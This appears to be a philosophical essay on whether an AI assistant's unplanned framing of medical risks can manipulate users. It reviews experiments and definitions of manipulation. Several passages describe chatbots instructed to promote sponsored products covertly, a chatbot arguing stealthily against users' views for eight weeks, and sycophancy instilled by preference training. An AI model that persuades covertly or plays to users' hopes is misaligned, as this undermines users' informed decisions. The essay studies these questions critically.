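The backfire finding needs more support before anyone relies on it. Wise and colleagues call their study exploratory. It covers one issue, and they kept only 336 of the 514 people they recruited. The other 178 lost their connection, stopped before the sixth exchange or left the survey unfinished. If people who disliked a chatbot's slant were more likely to give up, the results from those who stayed would make the chatbots look more persuasive than they were. Some people also change their answers after any conversation, even a neutral one, so some of those who moved away from a chatbot's position may not have been reacting against it.

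*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) looked at status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an existing arrangement even when an alternative is at least as good. Its 1,100 participants talked to a chatbot that followed a fixed script and then presented a decision. The decisions came from a classic study by the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser. Participants had to divide a road safety budget, choose an investment, or pick one of two college teaching jobs.

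In the neutral version of the job question, the participant has just graduated and has offers from two colleges. College A is prestigious and offers a fair chance of a permanent post, while College B is less prestigious but offers a good chance. In a second version, the participant already works at College A and can stay or move to College B. In a third, the participant works at College B and can stay or move to College A. Pilli and Nallur deliberately added this status quo wording, and they report robust biases in what people chose.

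Some of this attachment to the status quo may be reasonable. Someone who already works at a college probably has colleagues there and a home nearby, so telling participants that they work at College A changes the situation itself. A framing in the strict sense changes only the wording. For example, if the heart patient already takes tablets, the assistant could call the drug treatment "staying on your medication" instead of "medication". This may well have a weaker effect than changing the situation, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of wording alone.

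### Ranking a product and recommending it

Experiments on deliberate persuasion give a sense of scale for these effects. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so without any promotion, about 20% of choices should have fallen on sponsored books.

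| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot displayed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same instructions, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

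Ranking had by far the smallest effect. In the chatbot, it added about 7 percentage points to the 20% expected by chance, and the difference between the chatbot and the search page was not statistically significant. Instructions to persuade added about 41 points. The labels and the warning reduced that effect only slightly, and the reduction could have been due to chance.

An unplanned framing probably has less effect than the persuasion instructions did, because those chatbots were choosing their arguments to sell particular books. But the ranking figure may underestimate the effect, because in that condition the chatbot showed several books side by side, each with its original description. An assistant comparing treatments writes its own descriptions and may discuss one option at length before mentioning the other. In the purchase test by Alessa and colleagues, summaries with the wrong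 tone raised intended purchases by 32 points, which suggests that description can matter much more than position.

Each participant's detection score is the share of the products they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Most people noticed none, and even when the chatbot was openly trying to persuade, only 22.3% reported any, though those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. The very low scores for ranking are less surprising, because ranking changed few choices and so gave people little to detect.

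Salvi and colleagues also checked whether people valued the books they had chosen. Participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it in each condition, and the differences were not significant. Then the researchers told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points after persuasion and by 3.2 points after the chatbot had only displayed sponsored books first. It fell by 1.2 points among people who had used the search page, which could be chance. Most people who had kept their book kept it again, but a few seem to have minded the influence, even when the chatbot hadn't tried to persuade them.

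### Longer use and higher stakes

These experiments put a topic in front of people and measured the effect almost immediately, whereas ordinary use is more spread out. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot built to argue covertly against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally over eight weeks. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and participants in one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

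Eight weeks of the planted, quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a two-answer question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. These shifts correspond to about 51% and 60% on the scale used above for search summaries. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

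This is a good reason to be sceptical of large effects from short experiments, but it applies only partly when an assistant frames a personal decision. Economic policy presumably came up only occasionally in eight weeks of ordinary conversation, and the participants already had a view about it. The heart patient chooses to raise the subject, wants an answer, and may have no settled preference. But the patient will normally speak to a doctor before an operation, and the doctor may describe the risks differently. Customer reviews could displace a first impression from an AI summary, and perhaps a consultation can do the same.

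The stakes were also lower than in a decision about heart surgery. Participants chose garbage bags for an imaginary friend, or a book worth roughly a dollar to them. People may think harder about surgery, and a patient who reads the figures several times could notice that 90 survivors in 100 means 10 deaths. But expertise and care don't reliably protect people from framing. Physicians in the lung cancer experiment were as susceptible as patients, although they too were only imagining the choice. Evidence from real spending and portfolios suggests that assistants can influence decisions with lasting consequences, but it concerns advice as a whole, not the wording of a risk. None of these studies followed patients through an actual choice of treatment.

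Small effects would be difficult to detect even if researchers did follow patients. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group, many times more than any experiment described here, to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of patients choosing surgery. Yet if a million patients asked the same question and received the same framing, a rise of that size would mean 10,000 more operations.

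## Can there be manipulation without an intention to manipulate?

If a company that runs surgical clinics had caused 10,000 extra operations by telling an assistant how to word its answers, many people would say that it had manipulated the patients. It is less clear whether the patients would have been manipulated if the same wording had led to the same operations without anyone planning it. Philosophers wrote most definitions of manipulation with human manipulators in mind, and these usually require the manipulator to have some aim or attitude. Partly because of algorithms, several philosophers have since proposed definitions without this requirement.

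"Manipulation" is ordinarily a critical term for influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives examples such as guilt trips, peer pressure, exaggerating an option's advantages, and making people doubt their own judgment. But plenty of harmless influence also falls between persuasion and coercion. For example, dressing up for a job interview gives the interviewer little evidence of what the candidate is like day to day, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation.

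A definition of manipulation therefore has to specify what goes wrong. Some accounts define manipulation as bypassing or damaging a person's reasoning, others as tricking them into a faulty belief or emotion, and others as putting them under pressure. The assistant neither nags nor threatens the heart patient, so pressure seems irrelevant, and the question is whether "90 of 100 patients survive" tricks the patient or bypasses their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses nearly the same case, in which a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate to steer a patient towards an operation, and reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

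### Definitions that require a state of mind

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should respond to reasons, and emotions should suit the situation. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) explains that the ideals that count are the influencer's own. Suppose a surgeon thinks that patients are irrationally afraid of an operation and gives the odds as a survival rate to calm them. By Noggle's definition this isn't manipulation, even if the surgeon is wrong about the fear. It would be manipulation if the surgeon thought the fear was justified and used the same words to suppress it.

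Noggle has since revised the definition to cover pressure. People who give in to nagging often know that they shouldn't, so nobody has tricked them. *Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes, and acting against one's own better judgment counts as a mistake. A 2020 version still referred to an intention to cause the mistake. The 2025 definition doesn't mention intention, so it could be read as covering influence that nobody planned.

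Marcia Baron starts from character rather than single acts. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess: the manipulative person steers others too much, by the wrong means or towards the wrong ends. The opposite vice is influencing people too little, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home without objecting. In her view, manipulativeness is bad because the manipulative person doesn't regard others as capable of making their own decisions.

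Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. According to Graff, they also require the hiding to be intentional.

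In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), Klenk objects that a lot of manipulation is out in the open. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her how frightened her parents will be. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.

Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices. Some readers in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues noticed that the persuading chatbot favoured certain books. It would be odd to conclude that the chatbot manipulated everyone except those readers, since it followed the same instructions with all of them. Klenk thinks whether someone acts manipulatively should depend on what they do, not on how alert the target is.

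### Brandon's message

The main reason to hold that manipulation requires a state of mind is that too much would count as manipulation otherwise. Graff gives the example of Alice, who uses an imaginary social media site called Sharely. One evening the site's learning algorithm fills her feed with photos of friends at parties, and she becomes dissatisfied with her own evenings at home. An advertisement for concert tickets then appears, and she buys two. The advertisement appears at that moment because the algorithm has learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements in the evening after seeing such photos.

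In a variation, Alice has been looking at the same kind of photos, but instead of the advertisement she gets a message from her friend Brandon asking if she wants to go to the concert. She feels just as insecure, and her decision to go may be no better reasoned. Yet Brandon hasn't manipulated her, because he didn't know how she felt and so could hardly have meant to take advantage of it.

The heart patient might hear from a friend who has had the operation that 90 of 100 patients survive. The friend might put it that way simply because the surgeon did. This could affect the patient's decision as much as the assistant's answer does, but nobody would accuse the friend of manipulation.

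Intention also seems to matter where some influence is unavoidable. Defenders of nudging sometimes argue that a doctor has to describe the risk somehow, so choosing one wording on purpose can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some accidental bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him.

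An accidental bump would also have left the rival on the platform, but it would have been much less serious. A passenger who swings a heavy bag around without looking can still be at fault, though, even with no particular victim in mind. So the subway case shows that intention can make an influence worse, but it doesn't show that unintended influence is always innocent.

### Whose intention would it be?

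Graff agrees that Brandon hasn't manipulated Alice, but argues that definitions based on intention are hard to apply to algorithms. If Sharely manipulates Alice, the intention must belong to the company, to someone who works there, or to the algorithm, and Graff finds problems with each.

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions, and most theories of group intention reduce them to the intentions of individual members. We could still attribute an intention to a company whenever doing so helped explain its decisions, but companies carefully control what they say about those decisions, so their statements are poor evidence. Any intention we can establish is also likely to be too general to show manipulation. Nys and Engelen find a manipulative intention in Google's advice to app makers on how to maximise revenue, but Graff replies that the advice does not show what kinds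 of influence Google intends to use.

Looking for a guilty individual may not help either. A company can cause harm that none of its employees could reasonably have foreseen, even if the company as a whole could have. Nobody can intend what they couldn't foresee, so each employee can plausibly deny having intended the result.

That leaves the algorithm. Graff doesn't try to prove that algorithms lack intentions, but thinks the claim that they have them is too controversial for critics of harmful online influence to base their argument on.

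These objections have little force against intended steering, because the purpose of the clinic company's instruction is fairly obvious. But when the influence is unplanned, the problem is worse for an assistant than for Sharely. Sharely's owner at least wants something from Alice, since it profits when she clicks on an advertisement and rewards the algorithm for producing clicks. The assistant's developer gains nothing if the patient chooses surgery.

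Intentions may be more plausible in an assistant that plans and carries out long tasks than in a social media feed. But even if assistants can have intentions, a habit of phrasing need not express any goal, just as people who pick up a charming accent aren't necessarily trying to charm anyone.

### Manipulating people without noticing

A defender of the intention requirement could weaken it. In later work, Baron argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants and recklessness about how one does it. The manipulator need not be aware of this aim.

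Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives who show her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but it seems natural to call her generosity manipulative. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Some philosophers would deny that Joan manipulates anyone. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that young children can also seem manipulative before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

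Joan has resentments and hopes, and presumably some part of her wants her relatives to feel bad. It is much harder to find an unconscious motive behind an assistant's sentence about survival rates. But Joan would probably give fewer presents if they had no effect on her relatives, and similarly, the assistant would probably have learned in training to use the hopeful wording less if it had no effect on raters.

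Baron's combination of aim and recklessness may fit the developer better than the assistant. A developer wants raters to approve of the assistant's answers, and could be reckless about how training produces that approval. But this would at most be manipulation aimed at approval, because the developer never aimed to get patients to have surgery.

### Definitions that do without intention

The philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson summarise their view that manipulation does not require intention in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that interest users, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows American users extremist videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some users like the videos, and others find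 them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer did not foresee this, yet it is tempting to say that something has manipulated these users.

If we simply dropped the intention requirement, we would count some cases as manipulation that aren't. Pepp and colleagues describe Daniel, who has been sober for three months and recently left a partner with whom he used to drink. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's face has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

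Their solution is to ask why the influence is there. If X (a person, an institution or a machine) does something that influences Y, this is manipulation only if its tendency to influence Y, or others relevantly like Y, in that way helps explain why X does it. Extremist videos fill the feed partly because they keep people watching, whereas the stranger's looks are not explained by their effect on Daniel, and Brandon would have sent his message however Alice was feeling. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the influence must also bypass the person's rational decision-making.

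Klenk defines manipulation as "careless influence", in which the manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to them any reasons they may have for doing so. The manipulator need not want to deceive anyone and may even believe that the person has excellent reasons. A parent who uses whatever works to get a child to do something is therefore manipulating the child. Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and this kind is often permissible.

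Klenk's later paper, *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), uses the term "indifference" instead of "carelessness" and allows the aim to be a function, such as a recommendation button's function of keeping people watching. In one example, a website owner uses software that tries out different designs and automatically adopts whichever sells most. The winning design may contain a trick the owner never thought of. The owner has still manipulated customers, because the design is there to be effective and nobody cared how it worked. Purely accidental influence doesn't count as manipulation.

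*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organises possible definitions around four factors: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Under its proposed definition, which leaves out harm, a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Such an incentive could come from training that rewarded the system for changing people. The phrase "as if" avoids any claim about what goes on in a machine's mind. One sign of intent would be that the system tries another way to change the person when the first fails.

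Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that we should hold AI-generated content to stricter standards than we usually apply to people. Under Tarsney's definition, whether a statement is manipulative depends only on its effect, not on where it came from. A statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those in which they had the relevant information and could think the choice over properly.

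The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one more possibility, that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This would trace the manipulation back to the designer without requiring intent, but it can't be a complete definition, because we would still need to know which ways of influencing people are manipulative.

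### Verdicts on the three versions

The table shows how these accounts apply to the heart patient, assuming for now that the survival wording bypasses the patient's judgment to some extent.

| Account | Intended steering | Trained-in influence | By-product influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle in 1996: an attempt to make someone fall short of ideals | Yes, if the company believes the wording makes patients less cautious than they should be | No, because nobody attempts to influence the patient | No, because nobody attempts to influence the patient |
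| Noggle in 2025, read without an intention: influence that works through a mistake | Yes, if choosing because of the wording is a mistake | Yes, if choosing because of the wording is a mistake | Yes, if choosing because of the wording is a mistake |
| Baron: an aim pursued recklessly | Yes, because the company wants bookings and doesn't care how it gets them | Not towards surgery, but possibly towards approval of the answer | No, because nobody has an aim that the wording serves |
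| Susser and colleagues: deliberately hidden influence | Yes, if the company means patients not to notice | No, because nobody hid the influence on purpose | No, because nobody hid the influence on purpose |
| Pepp and colleagues: the effect on people helps to explain the behaviour | Yes, because the company chose the wording for its effect on bookings | Yes for reassurance, but doubtful for the choice of surgery | No, because the wording would be there even if it affected nobody |
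| Klenk: purposeful influence that is indifferent to revealing reasons | Yes, because the company chose the wording to sell operations | Yes for reassurance, if raters would have liked the wording however little it told them | No, provided that "purposeful" has a narrow sense |
| Carroll and colleagues: acting as if pursuing an incentive to change people covertly | Yes, if the assistant adapts its answers to get more bookings | Doubtful, because training rewarded reassurance but a fixed phrase shows little sign of intent | No, because training gave no incentive to affect the patient |
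| Tarsney: leading people away from choices they would endorse | Depends on what the patient would choose after careful thought | Depends on what the patient would choose after careful thought | Depends on what the patient would choose after careful thought |
| Designer's lack of care | Yes, because the company wanted the effect | Depends on whether the developer took enough care | Depends on whether the developer took enough care |

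Pepp and colleagues and Klenk come closest to separating trained-in from by-product influence. But whether trained-in influence counts as manipulation on their accounts depends on which effect we ask about. Raters rewarded the survival wording because it reassured them, not because it made people more likely to choose surgery. On a strict reading, the assistant may manipulate the patient into feeling reassured, but the patient's extra willingness to have the operation is a side effect.

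If I frighten someone to enjoy their reaction and they run into the road, I have manipulated their feelings but not where they ran. I may well be to blame for the accident, but for a different reason. The patient's case seems similar. They lean towards the operation because they feel reassured, which may make the distinction seem too fine, but calling the whole influence manipulation would hide the fact that nothing in training favoured surgery.

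Raters may not be "relevantly like" the patient, as the condition from Pepp and colleagues requires. Someone who compares answers for pay, with no illness and no decision to make, may find a sentence pleasant for reasons that don't apply to a frightened patient. The condition fits better if the developer also trains on approval from real users, some of whom are ill. It would fit completely if the developer trained the assistant on which treatment people went on to book, but that case would resemble Sharely.

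Sycophancy is a clearer case. If raters rewarded agreement because it made them feel they were right, then training selected for the same effect that the assistant has on a patient when it echoes the patient's hopes. The assistant also adapts to each user, which is closer to the as-if intent that Carroll and colleagues look for than giving everyone the same phrase.

Under Klenk's second condition, whether the wording is manipulative depends on why raters liked it. They may have found "90 of 100 patients survive" easier to understand. If so, the wording is there partly because it helps people see their reasons, and the influence isn't manipulative. If they would have preferred the soothing version even when it told them less, the influence is manipulative. A rating that records only which answer was better doesn't show why the rater preferred it.

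Some people will resist calling even the reassurance manipulative because human habits form in much the same way. A doctor who used to give death rates might drift over the years into giving survival rates, without thinking about it, because patients seem calmer. The doctor's habit meets the condition set by Pepp and colleagues just as well as the assistant's does. We might call the doctor a little manipulative, as with Joan, or say that this is just a kind bedside manner. I don't think our reactions to the doctor are firm enough to refute the account, but they suggest that "manipulation" can be a mild charge here.

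### By-product influence with a longer history

The intention-free accounts don't always excuse by-product influence, either. So far we have assumed that the assistant's medical sources reported survival rates merely out of convention. But suppose surgeons originally adopted the convention because patients who heard survival rates agreed to operations more readily. The wording's effect on patients would then help to explain why the assistant uses it, although the explanation would depend on authors who wrote long before the assistant existed.

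Read literally, the condition from Pepp and colleagues is then satisfied. It is also satisfied if the assistant copies a sentence from a clinic's web page that the clinic worded to attract patients. It seems better to accept that an assistant can pass on someone else's manipulation without adding any of its own, which means that by-product influence is free of manipulation only if its sources are. Counting only the assistant's own training would give the expected verdict, but that restriction is hard to justify if the account is meant to follow the explanation wherever it leads.

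Klenk's account has a different problem. It excludes by-product influence because the wording has no purpose regarding the patient. But the answer as a whole is meant to tell the patient about two treatments and so change what they believe. If that purpose satisfies the first condition, whether the answer counts as manipulation depends on whether the assistant cares about revealing reasons. Klenk doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons, because they may not grasp what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. Klenk acknowledges that all generative AI might then count as manipulative, which would be unhelpful.

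The functional reading avoids this problem. If a recommendation button can have a function without understanding anything, a sentence can have the function of revealing reasons without the assistant understanding them. Developers reward accuracy and clarity, so much of what an assistant writes has that function. The survival wording in the by-product version has no function beyond reporting the result, so it need not be counted as manipulation on this account.

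Tarsney's definition does not distinguish between the three versions, and a patient who cares only about getting the right treatment may think that is correct. However, under this definition, the same sentence can manipulate one patient and not another. The gap between the two groups in the original lung cancer experiment implies that the wording determined the choice of at least 17 in every 100 people. After seeing both wordings and thinking it over, some of those people would presumably choose surgery and others radiation. By Tarsney's definition, the survival wording manipulates only those who would choose radiation, and the mortality wording only those who would choose surgery.

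The 2025 version of Noggle's account has the same difficulty if we read it as not requiring an intention. A person whose choice depends on the wording has probably made a mistake under one of the wordings, but we can't tell which, because neither wording is neutral. If an intention is required, we can avoid this problem by considering what the influencer took to be a mistake. Otherwise, we need an independent standard for how worried a patient should be about a 10% risk of death.

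Perhaps no single definition will work, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble clear cases of manipulation. The relevant features include an intention to operate people like a mechanism, exploitation of their psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects. On this view, intended steering is the most manipulative of the three versions because it adds an intention to whatever features they all share. Trained-in and by-product influence would probably be about equally manipulative, since the patient sees the same words and has the same weaknesses in both. This view fits ordinary usage fairly well, but it lacks the sharp line that a regulator might want.

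*Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, also by Klenk, distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated. It holds that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant way, and that technology can enable such injustices. A patient could then be manipulated even if no person or machine had acted manipulatively. But a convention in medical writing isn't obviously an injustice, so this account probably doesn't change the conclusion about by-product influence.

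### Explaining a neural network's habits

Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues are moving in the right direction but objects that it is often impossible to explain the output of a complex learning system. Accounts based on explanation are of little use in those cases. Sharely's owner shouldn't escape criticism just because its algorithm is opaque. Graff therefore turns from manipulation to predictable risks to users' autonomy.

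The objection confuses two kinds of explanation. It is very hard to trace how billions of numbers inside a model produced "survive" instead of "die" in one particular answer. But Pepp and colleagues ask a less demanding question, which is whether the wording's effect on people helps to explain why the assistant has the habit. Biologists can show that a moth's colouring spread because it hid moths from birds without tracing how each gene produces each scale. Similarly, a developer can investigate what training selected for without understanding the model's inner workings.

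A good start would be for the developer to ask the model a few thousand questions about medical risks before and after preference training, and count how often each version reports survival. The same kind of comparison could show whether preference training inflated the hotel summaries.

A rise after training still wouldn't show that the wording spread because it reassured people. Raters may have preferred short answers, which happened to report survival more often. So the developer should also show raters pairs of answers that differ only in this wording, and ask separately how reassuring and how clear they find each one. It could then retrain the model after adjusting the ratings so that neither wording had an advantage. If the habit disappeared, that would be strong evidence that raters' reactions had produced it.

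Often, both the sources and preference training will influence the model's wording. Suppose the model reported survival 80% of the time before preference training because its sources did. The raters' slight preference in the earlier calculation multiplies the odds of the survival wording by about 7.4. The odds would rise from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1, so the model would use that wording about 97% of the time. Of every 97 patients who read it, about 80 would have read it without preference training.

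Pepp and colleagues require only that the effect on people partly explain the behaviour, so this habit meets their condition. But it seems strange to say that the assistant manipulated all 97 patients when preference training made a difference to only about 17 of them, and nobody can tell which 17. It may be more accurate to call the habit manipulative and say how much of it the raters' reactions explain. This would make manipulation a matter of degree, as Cohen suggests, though for a different reason.

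Klenk proposes another test, comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this user. A large difference would be a sign of indifference. The test could help find poor answers, but it can't distinguish trained-in influence from by-product influence. An answer that follows a clumsy medical convention may differ from the ideal answer just as much as one shaped by raters' preferences.

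A developer can do all of this, because it has the earlier versions of its model and the raters' choices. Outsiders can make the basic comparison only for open models whose makers publish both versions. Otherwise, they have to rely on what the developer reports. This is a limitation, but definitions based on intention are no easier to apply, because a company's intentions are at least as hard to establish from outside and an experiment can't reveal them.

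Even a complete set of these experiments would not show whether the influence bypasses rational decision-making, which Pepp and colleagues also require for manipulation, because raters' preferences can't reveal this. A researcher would have to study patients, for instance by checking whether those who read the survival wording can still say how many people die, and whether they stand by their choice after seeing both figures. If they understand the risk and stand by the choice, the wording may have calmed them without bypassing their judgment, and the trained-in version would not be manipulation.

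## If it is not manipulation, can the influence still wrong the user?

People can have a complaint against someone who influenced them without manipulating them. A doctor who carelessly reads a patient someone else's test results hasn't manipulated anyone, but still owes that patient an apology. An assistant's unplanned framing might give the heart patient the same kind of complaint.

### Harm, wrong and bad luck

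In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Feinberg defines harm as the thwarting of a person's interests. People have an interest in anything they stand to gain or lose by, such as their health. An earthquake or bad luck can also thwart an interest, and in everyday speech we call that harm too. But only people can "invade" an interest, and the law is usually concerned with this kind of harm.

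Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, distinguishes wronging someone from merely acting wrongly. If Ali wrongs Cat, Cat can usually demand something from Ali, such as an explanation, an apology or compensation.

The heart patient could be harmed, wronged or simply unlucky. Suppose the survival wording tips the patient towards the operation, the patient dies in it, and the drugs would have given them several more good years. The wording has left this patient worse off, whether or not anyone wronged them. Or suppose the clinic company planted the wording, but the patient would have chosen the operation anyway and recovers fully. The company has not harmed this patient, yet many people would say it owes them an apology for trying to sway them. Finally, suppose the assistant gives the odds both ways, and the patient thinks them over for a week, chooses the operation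 and is one of the ten who die. This patient has been unlucky, but has no grounds for complaint against anyone.

It is hard to say whether the by-product version wrongs the patient. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* uses the example of Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife is unfaithful. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, the result would have been tragic, but it wouldn't have come from an injustice. A wording that reaches the patient through a convention in medical writing looks more like the dream than like Iago's trick. Unlike the dream, though, the wording was produced by an assistant that a company trained, tested and released.

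### Putting someone's autonomy at risk

Graff offers a way to criticise such influence without settling whether it is manipulation. On the autonomy risk view, an influence is wrongful, other things equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. The wrong is a kind of negligence. A housing company that neglects a building is in the wrong when it collapses on the tenants, whatever the company intended. Nobody has to prove damage, either. Exposing people to asbestos puts them at undue risk, even if we never learn whether it gave a particular person cancer. By the same reasoning, the heart patient wouldn't have to show that the wording changed their decision.

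The first of Graff's two conditions for autonomy is that people can, often enough, act on genuine reasons. Someone with a toothache has a good reason to visit a dentist who can treat it. If the dentist bribed their way through dental school and can't treat it, the patient acts on something that only looks like a good reason. Graff lists misleading framing among the influences that can make a nonreason look like a reason.

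The survival wording is a less obvious case than the bogus dentist. The fact that 90 of 100 patients survive is a good reason to consider the operation, but the assistant's choice to write "90 survive" instead of "10 die" isn't a reason for or against it, because the odds are the same. If a patient would accept the operation after one wording and refuse it after the other, their decision depends on something that isn't a reason, even though every reason they could give would be a real one.

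The second condition is that people's decisions fit their wider commitments and plans. There are often good reasons for several options, and autonomous people choose between them based on what they have already decided to care about. In Graff's example, Alice wants to spend her free evenings learning French, but Sharely keeps tempting her to go out. She may have a real reason to go each time, and one evening hardly matters, but after many of them her evenings no longer follow from her own plans.

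Surgery is different, because a single decision can determine whether someone completes the projects they care about. Suppose the drugs are safer at first, the operation gives better odds over five years, and the patient's daughter is getting married in two months. If the patient wants above all to be at the wedding, the drugs fit that commitment better. A reassuring sentence about the operation could make the patient overlook that commitment.

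### From a social media feed to an assistant

Graff applies this view to social media companies, which train their algorithms to get clicks regardless of whether a post or advertisement gives people reasons. The algorithms can also detect passing moods from signals such as cursor movements, and they exploit those moods whenever doing so gets more clicks. Only part of this applies to an assistant.

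The profit motive mostly doesn't apply, except in the version with the clinic company. Preference training also takes more account of an answer's quality than training for clicks does, because raters will usually mark down an answer they can see is false or unhelpful. But they can't mark down a slant they don't notice.

The point about moods applies better to assistants, which don't need cursor movements because people tell them how they feel. A sycophantic assistant plays to a patient's stated hopes much as Sharely plays to Alice's insecurity. Graff concedes that a feed can't be expected to know its users' personal commitments. But the patient may well have told the assistant about the wedding, so an answer that works against that commitment is harder to excuse.

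The comparison with asbestos is the weakest step. Graff accepts that the comparison holds only if people are generally better able to exercise their autonomy when they aren't using social media. The philosophers Nys and Engelen object that accidental features of our surroundings lead us to choose badly anyway. Graff replies that feeds, unlike daily life, target individual weaknesses. But an assistant that gives everyone the survival wording isn't targeting anyone. Without the assistant, the patient would have read a leaflet or listened to a surgeon, and in the by-product version most medical texts report survival too. The assistant then adds little or no risk, and by explaining both treatments it may leave the patient better able to decide.

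A critic could answer that we should compare the assistant's answer with the better one its developer could easily have provided. A housing company can't excuse a rotten staircase by pointing out that its tenants would otherwise sleep outdoors. This standard seems fair for something people rely on, but it is stricter than Graff's test of whether an influence is likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. The by-product wording will seldom be a wrong by Graff's standard, but it could be by the stricter one if it has a substantial effect and the developer could have avoided it.

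The requirement that the influencer be able to refrain also needs adjusting. Sharely could choose not to show Alice the advertisement, but an assistant that answers the patient has to word the risk somehow. Its developer can have it give more than one wording, but can't entirely avoid influencing patients.

The patient asked for help, while Alice never asked for concert tickets. The patient's request probably makes the influence as a whole easier to justify, but it doesn't excuse the part that comes from the framing. Someone who asks for advice invites influence by facts and arguments, not by the choice of a verb. Asking also tends to go with trust, and in the search experiment trust made people easier to sway with benefit summaries.

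### One wording, a million patients

Suppose a million patients ask the assistant the same question. If the answer gave the odds both ways, 60% would choose the operation. With the survival wording, 65% do, and nobody is swayed against it. The wording has therefore changed 50,000 decisions. Each of the 650,000 patients who choose the operation has about a 1 in 13 chance of being one of those 50,000, but none of them can tell whether they are.

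If 10 in 100 die during the operation, about 5,000 of those 50,000 patients die in surgery they would otherwise not have had. The operation may save as many others over the following years, in which case the wording causes no extra deaths overall but still changes who dies and when. In all, 65,000 patients die in surgery, and each of their families faces the same 1 in 13 chance that the patient had the operation because of the wording.

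These totals seem too large to ignore, but it isn't obvious from them that anyone has been wronged. If no single patient has a complaint, a million patients don't have one either, however bad the total. Anyone who argues from scale has to show either that each patient has a small complaint, or that something is wrong besides what happens to each patient.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, discusses a case that supports the first option. Someone wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond shared with one neighbour would give that neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harmful exposure. Dumping it in a river would give each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that the river poisons at least one person is

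1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If people have a right only against risks above some threshold, the pond could violate a right while the river violates none. The river would then look like the better choice, although it is far more likely to hurt someone. If we drop the threshold, even the slightest risk violates a right, so making toast would violate the neighbours' rights because it could start a fatal fire.

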